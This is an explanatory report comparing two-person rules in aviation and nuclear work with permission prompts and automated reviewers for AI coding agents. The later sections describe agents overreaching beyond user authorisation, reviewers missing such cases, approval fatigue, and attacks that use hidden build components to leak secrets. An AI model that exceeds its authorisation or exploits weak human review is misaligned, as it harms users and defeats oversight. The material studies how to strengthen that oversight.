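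The evidence was on a recorder aboard the plane, and anyone who had looked at the data from even ten of those flights would probably have found the habit. The pilots had little reason to notice it, since they had taken off safely every time. Two pilots who regularly fly together can also start to accept the same omission as normal, and then neither is likely to point it out.

Recorded data is especially useful here because it shows what people did, regardless of what they said or signed. But it works only for checks that leave a physical trace. A recorder can show whether a pilot moved the controls, and a cockpit microphone can pick up an answer, but neither shows whether the pilot looked at the flap dial. Dismukes and Berman suggest using eye-tracking in training to check this, because a glance of less than about a third of a second is too short to take in the information.

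### When the checker is junior

On the 60 flights, monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers at the controls, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of captains' deviations. Berman could not tell whether the first officers had missed the other deviations or noticed them and said nothing. If they noticed as many as captains did, they spoke up less than half as often. Captains may also have chosen to take the controls in worse weather, which would have left their first officers busier.

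Simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite suggest that rank affects what pilots say. Captains tended to correct a colleague with a command, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. But when researchers asked why they had let an error pass, both captains and first officers most often said it had seemed too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

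Airlines use crew resource management training to teach pilots to share information and question each other's decisions. This can make a first officer more willing to mention a doubt and a captain more willing to listen, but it doesn't directly help either of them notice that a switch is wrong. If training brought first officers up to the captains' level, they would still catch only about 28% of deviations, up from 12%.

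By 2010, most airlines taught crew resource management, but years of training had not eliminated the difference between captains and first officers. Berman and Dismukes called it a stubborn problem without a solution, and they describe no trial of training that did eliminate it.

Some of their suggestions would require less courage from the junior pilot. A captain can say before the flight, "I expect I will make errors", and tell the first officer to point them out, so a first officer who speaks up is following an instruction. Airlines can also require pilots to call out a measurement, such as "twenty knots fast". Reporting a number is easier than telling a captain that the approach looks unsafe, and the captain also learns what to fix.

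A rule that requires a challenge is not enough by itself. On eight of the 60 flights, the plane had not met the airline's limits for a stable approach by the required height, but the crew continued to land even though the rules called for them to abandon the approach. All eight planes became stable before landing, which probably made the crews more comfortable doing it again.

Dismukes and Berman also propose a direct test in which a simulator instructor privately asks one pilot to make a deliberate error and sees whether the other catches it. The test measures how often pilots catch errors, and it gives those who miss one feedback that ordinary flights almost never provide.

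Knowing a colleague well can help or hurt. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, compared with 14.2 for other crews, though there were only eight such flights. Familiarity may make it easier to coordinate and speak up. But Degani and Wiener describe a captain who took off without flaps and admitted growing complacent with a "highly competent" first officer, which sounds like social loafing.

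### A second person with nothing to check

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually wait in the cockpit until the pilot returned.

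In 2016, EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. German airlines argued that the rule did not make flights safer and could create new security risks, partly because the cockpit door had to stay open longer during each change.

The two-person cockpit rule was meant to stop a pilot from acting alone. Nuclear sites have much more detailed two-person rules for the same danger. A flight attendant might deter a pilot, call for help or open the door for the captain. But the attendant has no checklist to read or instrument to verify, and usually hasn't learned what the controls do. The Germanwings co-pilot began the descent by turning a knob to select a lower altitude, which pilots do on every flight.

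## Two-person rules and independent verification in nuclear work

The American rule for nuclear weapons requires two people who both know the task well enough to recognise a wrong move. A flight attendant watching a pilot turn the altitude knob wouldn't meet that standard, because the attendant can't tell whether the new altitude is right. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), revised in 2022, calls this rule the two-person concept. ("Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons.) The rule is meant to prevent anyone from having an opportunity to act alone and unnoticed in doing something incorrect or unauthorised to a weapon, its delivery system or a critical component.

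### Who can be one of the two

A commander authorises each member of a two-person team, and a supervisor confirms that the person meets the requirements. Each member must:

- hold a certificate from a programme that screens people for reliability;
- know the safety and security requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly;
- have completed training in nuclear weapons surety;
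- have an assignment to do that particular task.

An armed guard who could easily stop a thief would therefore not qualify for a maintenance job without being able to tell a correct cable connection from a wrong one. The rules also require team members to stop a wrong act immediately and report it, so a junior technician who interrupts a senior one is following an instruction. The nurse at UCSF, by contrast, didn't feel she had permission to stop the process.

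Two people with only interim certification can't form a two-person team, and neither can a person inside the restricted area and the person who controls its entrance. An unqualified visitor, such as an electrician making a specific repair, needs an escort of two qualified people, who must both be able to recognise a wrong act.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how to get around a weapon's protections against unauthorised detonation. Presumably, a partner without that knowledge could watch such a person closely and still not recognise a dangerous act.

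The US Air Force's two-person rule is more flexible than the common popular description, in which the two people must keep each other in sight at all times. One member may go briefly out of sight if constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible, and a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the restricted area. A violation occurs when someone alone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component.

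During some missile maintenance, the team secures a door with two combination locks instead of keeping watch, and nobody may know both combinations. In one version, the team also puts a numbered seal on the door and confirms the number with someone off site, once when they attach the seal and again when they break it. Anyone who secretly opened the door would have to replace the seal with another that had the same number.

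### How Minuteman crews share control of a launch

Minuteman III missiles stand in underground silos, and crews of two officers control them from separate underground launch centres. In outline, a launch requires these steps:

1. A crew receives a launch order that contains a code.
2. The officers open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
3. They take out a sealed code and compare it with the one in the order.
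4. If the codes match, each officer turns a launch key at the same time as the other.
5. A crew in another launch centre does the same.

The two locks prevent an officer from taking out the sealed codes alone. Comparing the codes protects against a forged or garbled order. According to *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. An officer who stole a colleague's key would still need a second person to turn it.

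None of this would stop two officers who agreed to launch without an order, or one who forced the other at gunpoint. The other launch centres protect against that. Under the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two centres must normally be able to monitor each missile and cancel a launch command. If only one centre sends a command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the other crews a chance to notice and cancel it.

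The keys and the timer have opposite defaults. A launch crew can't act until the second officer turns a key, so an absent or unwilling partner blocks the launch. After another centre sends a command, the countdown continues unless a crew notices the command and cancels it. Approval prompts that wait indefinitely work like the keys. An agent that announced an action and went ahead unless somebody objected would work like the timer, and the protection would depend on someone watching.

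If only one centre can still monitor and cancel, its crew normally removes the launch codes and keeps only the cancel code, so it can stop a launch but not start one. At higher levels of military readiness, the Air Force can let a single centre keep its launch codes. If the centre operates that way for an extended period, it needs two crews, four people in all, and both crews must authenticate an order.

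The Air Force also splits up the launch information before it reaches a crew. No individual, courier team or installation team may have the combination of codes and equipment that would reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon. At every crew change, a two-person team inspects numbered seals on the control equipment for signs that someone has opened it.

One officer at a time may sleep on duty, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act when the container of sealed codes is unlocked, when a seal on critical equipment is in doubt, or when only one centre has control. The same usually applies when a visitor is in the room. This makes long shifts manageable and reserves the second officer's full attention for the periods when one officer could do the most harm.

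These safeguards mainly prevent unauthorized launches. The US Department of Defense states that the president has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, and the crew's job is to check that an order is authentic. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning of attack, the codes would still match, and the two officers could not tell that the order was wrong. The barcode scanner at UCSF likewise could not detect an error in a medication order.

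### What screening adds

Separate locks and keys achieve little if both officers are willing to misuse them. The Defense Department therefore requires continuous evaluation of everyone who works with nuclear weapons, including their medical and psychological fitness. Someone can lose access temporarily because of an illness or trouble at home, but the department does not treat this as a punishment. That gives people less reason to hide a problem, though losing access may still worry them.

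Screening and pairing strengthen each other. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one officer in 1,000 would take part in an unauthorised launch. If the Air Force paired officers at random, both would be willing in one crew in a million. Screening that halved the share of willing officers would reduce this to one in four million. If officers worked alone, the same screening would only halve the danger.

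Conspirators don't pair up at random, though. One officer may recruit the other, or two friends with the same grievance may ask to work together. A crew in a different launch centre is harder to recruit, which is another reason to require more than one centre.

Screening also does little to prevent honest mistakes. A loyal, healthy and well-trained person can still load the wrong missile, as Air Force crews in North Dakota did in 2007.

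### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In late August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The bomber was supposed to carry 12 missiles without warheads, in two groups of six. Each group hung from a pylon, a frame that attaches under the wing.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a committee that advises the US defense secretary, traces the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used daily. Those documents still listed the original pylon, which nobody had prepared for the flight, so its missiles still contained warheads,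 which are not visible from the outside.

Four groups at Minot should have discovered this before takeoff.

| Group | Required check | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Check the payload and safety status of every weapon before any other work begins | Checked improperly and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles | Check the payload, then connect the trailer | Skipped the required check and connected the trailer while the breakout crew was still working |
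| Crew chief at the bomber | Check the payload before accepting the missiles | Did not follow the procedure |
| Aircrew | Check the payload and safety status of every missile on both pylons | Did not follow the procedure |

A separate crew loaded the missiles onto the bomber. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, report that this crew did not check whether the missiles were in a safe condition. Somebody had removed that step from the loading checklist in the previous ten years.

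After landing, the bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. The convoy crew there then followed the proper procedure and found the warheads, though they too had probably expected missiles without warheads, since that was the plan.

### Why four groups missed the same warheads

If each of the four groups had missed 10% of such errors, and their misses had been unrelated, only one error in 10,000 would have got past all four. At Minot, however, everyone apparently believed from the start that the missiles had no warheads. The board thought this belief might explain why crews ignored the procedure, but noted that the procedure was the same for every payload. The check existed to establish whether a missile had a warhead, so assuming there wasn't one was not a good reason to skip it.

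The board also interviewed other crews and found considerable confusion about what the rules required. The breakout crew and aircrew checklists told them to "verify which payload is installed", and some people did not think this meant a physical check. Someone who verifies a payload by reading a work schedule will repeat any mistake in the schedule, so having more people check the same way would not have made finding the warheads more likely.

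Several older safeguards had also weakened. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but crews had got into the habit of connecting the trailer before the check was finished, to save time. Staff had once marked pylons that carried no warheads by putting placards on several sides and orange cones all around, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of roughly printer-size paper, placed somewhere on the pylon.

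Crews also used to confirm serial numbers and sign a form each time bomber weapons changed hands. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bombers but kept it for long-range missile warheads. Signatures alone might not have prevented the mistake, because the missiles' numbers would have matched the outdated work documents. But the base also kept a sheet for each pylon that listed its missiles and warheads by serial number. A crew that compared the pylon with that sheet should have realised that the warheads were still in place.

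The two-person concept couldn't compensate for any of this. It prevents people from being alone with a nuclear weapon, but the many people around these weapons didn't know what they were handling. The weapons also sat at Barksdale for nine hours without special protection because staff there didn't know they had them. A rule for critical items works only if people correctly identify those items. Likewise, a permission system that requires a second person to approve an agent's dangerous commands won't help if it classifies a dangerous command as routine.

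Inspectors had not noticed how far practice had drifted from the written procedures. According to the Defense Science Board, some inspections required a unit to prepare as few as one aircraft. Spencer and colleagues add that bases were supposed to send local changes to headquarters for review but rarely did, because nobody held them accountable. The crews' shortcuts had become habits, much as the Gulfstream pilots' shortcuts had.

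Other reviews looked for causes higher up. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in 2008, described an erosion of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. Both the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general had to resign after this incident and another, in which the military sent missile parts instead of helicopter batteries to Taiwan.

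The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back serial-number checks and signatures, and storing nuclear weapons separately from missiles without warheads. Separate storage is especially useful because it doesn't require anyone to be vigilant when missiles are collected. A crew that collects the wrong pylon from a building with no nuclear weapons can't take a nuclear weapon by mistake.

According to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*, the board's review about three and a half years after the incident found that the Air Force had made progress, and it recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

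### Checking an act as it happens or afterwards

At nuclear power plants and other energy sites, unlike on launch crews, an operator leaving a valve in the wrong position is a bigger concern than one person seizing control. The usual remedy is independent verification, in which a second person checks the work later and so can find a mistake only after it has happened.

For some acts, checking afterward is too late. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the example of a jumper, a temporary electrical connection that could shut down critical equipment if an operator installed or removed it incorrectly. For such work it recommends concurrent dual verification. The operator and the verifier separately identify the right component and then agree on what to do. The verifier watches while the operator does it.

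In concurrent verification, the operator and verifier need to identify the component separately before they talk. If the operator points to a terminal and asks, "This one, right?", the verifier only has to agree, as in a primed check by two nurses. Even when done properly, the two people share the same time, place and conversation. Concurrent verification therefore gives up some independence in exchange for a chance to prevent the mistake.

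That makes it the better choice for irreversible acts, such as permanently deleting data. Independent verification suits acts whose results last long enough for people to inspect and correct them before they do harm. A site can use both for the same job. For example, two people might agree on which pump to shut down, and a third might return an hour later to check that the backup pump's water path is still open.

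A throttle valve controls flow by staying partly open, and someone who checks it later may not be able to tell whether it is open by the right amount. The department says the checker may need to watch the operator set it.

An approval prompt resembles concurrent verification because it comes before the act, but the developer usually doesn't identify the target separately. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, the folder's name is already in the prompt, and the developer only has to agree. To follow the department's method, the developer would first decide which folder to delete and then look at the agent's choice.

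The U.S. Department of Energy's guide, now archived, tells sites to choose which equipment gets a second check according to what would happen if someone left it in the wrong position. A site can exempt a part if the system would still work with that part set incorrectly, or if operators would immediately know about the error. But a light that shows a valve's position, like those operators had at Three Mile Island, isn't enough to exempt the valve. If a check would expose the verifier to significant radiation, the site should find another method, such as a reliable remote reading.

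### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The steam generators need this water to carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but their water couldn't get through because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. Nobody in the control room discovered this for eight minutes. Lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody noticed the other.

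Operators had closed both valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps and should have reopened them afterwards. The presidential commission that investigated the accident could not establish how the valves came to be closed. It thought that the operators might never have reopened them, that someone might have closed them later from outside the control room, or that the operators might have closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident.

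If nobody reopened the valves after the test, independent verification would have been an ideal way to catch the mistake. It was easy to reverse and did no harm until the plant needed emergency water, so operators had nearly two days to find it. A second operator could have gone to the valves after the test, read their labels and seen that they were closed.

A colleague who watched the test might have been less useful than a later verifier, because forgetting to reopen a valve involves no wrong movement to see. Airline crews, too, rarely caught omitted checks. A later verifier can still find the valve closed, even if nobody noticed the missed step when it happened.

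But if the operators closed the valves during the accident, a check after the test would have found them correctly open. Only someone watching the controls at the time could have prevented that mistake. A check covers only what happened before it, so its timing matters as much as the verifier's independence.

The closed valves left the plant without emergency feedwater for eight minutes. The commission concluded that this had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the operators' confusion. The reactor was damaged mainly because a different valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. After the accident, the NRC required nuclear plants to have procedures for verifying that staff had carried out operating tasks correctly.

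### Sagan's argument that extra safeguards can backfire

Three Mile Island had two emergency water lines so that one could still work if the other failed, but a single test closed the valves on both. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that people assigned to back each other up can also fail together. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argues that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

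*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons why this can happen. One is that safeguards meant to be independent can fail from the same cause. For example, a DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines that backed each other up, but damage to one part of the plane cut them all because they all ran through it. Among guards, the shared cause could be an insider who helps the attackers, and each new guard slightly increases the chance of hiring one.

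Sagan also warned of social loafing, which he called shirking. Norman applies this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers might have caught the error. This is only a guess, and the reviewers may instead have worked hard but all relied on the same faulty drawings, which would make the problem a shared cause rather than shirking.

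Finally, people may take greater risks because they feel protected. An operator might run a machine past its first safety limit because a second limit will stop it. This is especially hard to detect by studying the safeguard alone, because the second limit may work every time even as the operator's behaviour cancels out the extra safety it was supposed to provide.

The evidence for a shared cause at Minot is strong, because a single paperwork error lay behind the whole incident. Crews may also have relied on each other's checks, but the Defense Science Board did not report that they did. The crews' shortcuts fit a problem that Norman adds to Sagan's list, in which dedicated workers get around safety measures that stop them from finishing their work. Connecting the trailer early saved time on every move and only rarely created danger.

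### How many checkers are too many

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher who studies nuclear security, accepted Sagan's warning but argued that it did not prove extra guards useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the value of extra guards depends on the amount of shirking assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn instead reduces each guard's effectiveness by a fixed proportion, either 15% or 5%, for every guard added.

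The table shows what these assumptions imply if the force fails only when every guard fails, and the guards' failures are otherwise unrelated.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
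| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are worthless. Bunn finds this implausible, since experienced organisations around the world use large guard forces. But he had no data showing which curve is right, and the right curve may differ between sites. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism could backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way.

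A second guard helps in every column of the table, even under Sagan's assumption. The disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth guards. The Air Force's missile rules similarly require at least two authorised people for work on a weapon, but otherwise keep the number to the minimum the operation needs.

The table leaves out shared causes, which can make even the second person useless, and some benefits of having more people. A very small guard force may have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical jobs, whereas a larger one can make sure no insider works alone. (Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.) One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably couldn't. Guards who think they can win are also more likely to stay and fight.

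How an organisation adds people matters too. Bunn cites evidence that after 2001, some American nuclear plants increased security by making guards work longer hours or by hiring quickly, with less training and weaker background checks. Tired or poorly screened guards could be less effective even if they didn't shirk.

Westbrook's trial is still the best evidence that a second checker can reduce errors. In it, independent double-checks helped experienced nurses but showed no benefit for early-career ones. This supports the Air Force's requirement that both members of a pair be able to recognise a wrong act. At Barksdale, a competent crew examined the missiles and caught the error after four groups at Minot had failed to.

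Before the US Air Force tests its missile launch system electronically, a competent two-person team that did not help prepare the silo must make a "last-look inspection" of it. They physically confirm, for example, that the maintenance team disconnected the cable that would ignite the missile's first stage. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, the Air Force requires another complete inspection to catch any changes made since the first.

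Bunn proposed measuring the effect of guard numbers during the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold. He wanted outsiders to design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. An important weakness of the exercises is that guards know when they are being tested, so they may try harder than on an ordinary night.

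## Permission prompts in coding agents

In an experiment on approval prompts that Anthropic published in August 2026, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them but, unlike guards in a mock attack, didn't know which behaviour mattered. The aim was to see whether they would stop a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic also checked whether its automated reviewer would block the same 1,053 commands.

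The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

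Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have stopped about 16, so some commands were apparently hard for both to catch. Adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With this many testers, chance probably shifted the 13.6% by no more than about two percentage points. It is harder to know whether people would behave the same way at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a week's work. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. But if the testers thought the study was about how much code they produced, they may have hurried through the prompts.

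It is also unclear how experienced they were. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, while its chart caption, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, calls them "paid developers". Experience matters because a danger that is clear to a security engineer may look normal to someone else. For example, a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it can give an attacker control of the computer, but many developers install legitimate tools that way.

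Anthropic had an interest in a large gap, because it published the result to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default in a product it sells. The test's design may also have favoured the reviewer, which compares each command with the user's request. The swapped-in commands may have been unrelated to the tester's task and therefore easy for the reviewer to catch, whereas dangerous commands in real work often arise from the task itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

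The experiment also gives no false alarm rate for the reviewer or the testers, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Still, these objections seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, because even at half its measured catch rate, the reviewer would have stopped more than three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

### Whether answering prompts made the testers worse

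The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But fatigue that built up during the session can explain only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If the catch rate had stayed at 17% throughout, testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143.

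The decline may also have other causes, such as slower testers not reaching the later prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose half the testers read carefully, catch 30% of dangerous commands, and work too slowly to reach 50 prompts. The other half click quickly and catch 5% throughout. Early in the session, the two halves together would catch 17.5%. After 50 prompts, only the quick testers would be left and the catch rate would be 5%, though nobody had become less attentive.

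Testers may also have adjusted sensibly, since 50 harmless prompts are a good reason to expect another harmless one. In the Philadelphia hospital research, recent exposure to useless alarms was associated with slower responses in the small study but not in the larger one. An experiment could test for fatigue more directly by placing several dangerous commands at random points in each session, although a tester who caught one would probably start looking for more.

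Whatever the cause, testers who had answered 50 prompts were hardly checking them. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused routine prompts at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

### Whether experts review more carefully

The experiment measured how people respond to prompts while doing something else. It provides little evidence about an engineer who knows the system, suspects that a command could be dangerous and takes ten minutes to investigate it. Anthropic does not claim otherwise, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. People can do better when checking is their main task. In Westbrook's simulations, nurses working alone caught about two-thirds of planted errors.

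But experts may rarely review approval prompts that carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The types included reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Sixty-four percent of the developers often approved at least one type without close review.

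| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% |
| Not aware of one | 43% |

The difference between careful code reviewers and the rest could easily be due to chance. People who were aware of incidents reported more approval without close review than people who weren't, and this difference is larger. Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types. Having more at stake therefore doesn't guarantee more careful approval, which weakens the objection that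 Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose.

Developers who approve freely might compensate with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this among developers who gave their agents more autonomy. They found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. The data are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspicious ones.

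*Let the Agent Do It?* asked people more directly how they read prompts. It interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

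Most respondents said they adjust their effort to the apparent risk, much as nurses do with alarms. About 77% check requests more carefully if the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so if the request is unexpected. This could work well for dangers that are visible at a glance. But people have to read a prompt at least briefly to notice that it is unusual, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous, either because they didn't look or because they didn't recognise the danger.

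The same habit also leads people to scrutinise reading less than writing. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, yet if an agent reads a password and sends it to an attacker, nobody can undo the harm. Most respondents said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but they can only keep to that if they recognise from the prompt that a file contains such data.

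### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March article. It interprets the higher figure as a sign that many users approve commands without reviewing each one. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because the 3% of prompts that users refuse could include every dangerous command or none. The rate may have risen because developers became less careful, because the agent started proposing better commands, or because the more cautious users changed how they work.

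Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code asks them to approve one before it starts work. Inattention to commands could explain some of the difference, but plans also give users more to disagree with. A developer can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. Once they have accepted a plan to fix a bug and run the tests, most of the commands carry it out.

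The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Plans raise the questions that developers tend to care about. About two in five plans need changes, so people who read a plan carefully often find something to change, whereas people who read a command almost never do.

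Users' settings are better evidence that many have given up on reviewing commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter rule is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

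Some standing permissions, however, are a sensible way to save attention for other things. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines people who turned off every prompt with people who only wanted to stop approving each run of their own test suite.

These settings also affect which users and commands the 97% approval rate covers. People who dislike prompts the most have turned them off, so their sessions contribute few or no approvals. Standing rules remove the prompts for many routine commands, so the commands that still need approval should deserve somewhat more attention than average. A 97% approval rate for those commands is more worrying than the same rate for every command an agent runs.

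Organisations that rely on human approval can collect better evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends planting proposals that look ordinary but are materially wrong, and blocking them before they take effect. Dismukes and Berman suggested something similar for pilots in a simulator.

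### Commands shown without their effects

Unlike Anthropic's testers, developers often can't see the danger in the text of the command, and paying closer attention to the prompt won't help them in those cases. To find out how agents damage files in practice, Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems. The researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to have caused harm.

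They then labelled the causes, and a report could have more than one. The software around the model, which runs its commands and enforces its permissions, contributed to 218 reports. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168, and problems with user review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the permission prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

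One of their examples comes from OpenAI's Codex. A user asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The script changed only one word in one file, which the prompt could have shown in a few characters. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted would be agreeing to far more than this edit, and could not easily tell from the script how much more.

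These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 cases without approval also don't show that a prompt would have prevented the harm, since someone tired enough of prompts to turn them off might well have clicked yes. The figures do show two separate problems, and getting people to pay more attention would solve only one of them.

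The text of a command doesn't always show whether it is safe to run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in the project, so it can be harmless in one workspace and destructive in another that contains a dangerous tool. The researchers tested automated approvers on pairs of cases with the same request and the same command, only one of which was dangerous. Approvers that relied on the text blocked the command in both cases. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not unnecessary blocking, while observing the effects reduced both.

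A person who reads the same text faces the same problem. Unless they investigate what each command will do, they can only refuse both and lose useful work, or approve both and accept the harm.

Zhong and colleagues propose having users review changes to files instead of approving commands. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on a staged version of the files, then shows the user which ones it added, changed or deleted. The user can discard the changes before they reach the real files. Discarding changes can't undo the leak of a secret, so YoloFS asks for permission as soon as a program tries to read something sensitive. With the malicious component hidden in a routine build, the user would see a request to read a private login key, which is much more alarming than a request to run `cargo build`. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it (99%)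 and needed less user interaction. A long list of changed files could still tempt people to skim, but it would contain the information they need.

### Rules that users write themselves

People could also avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for the task. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by doing more than the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

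Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

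| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
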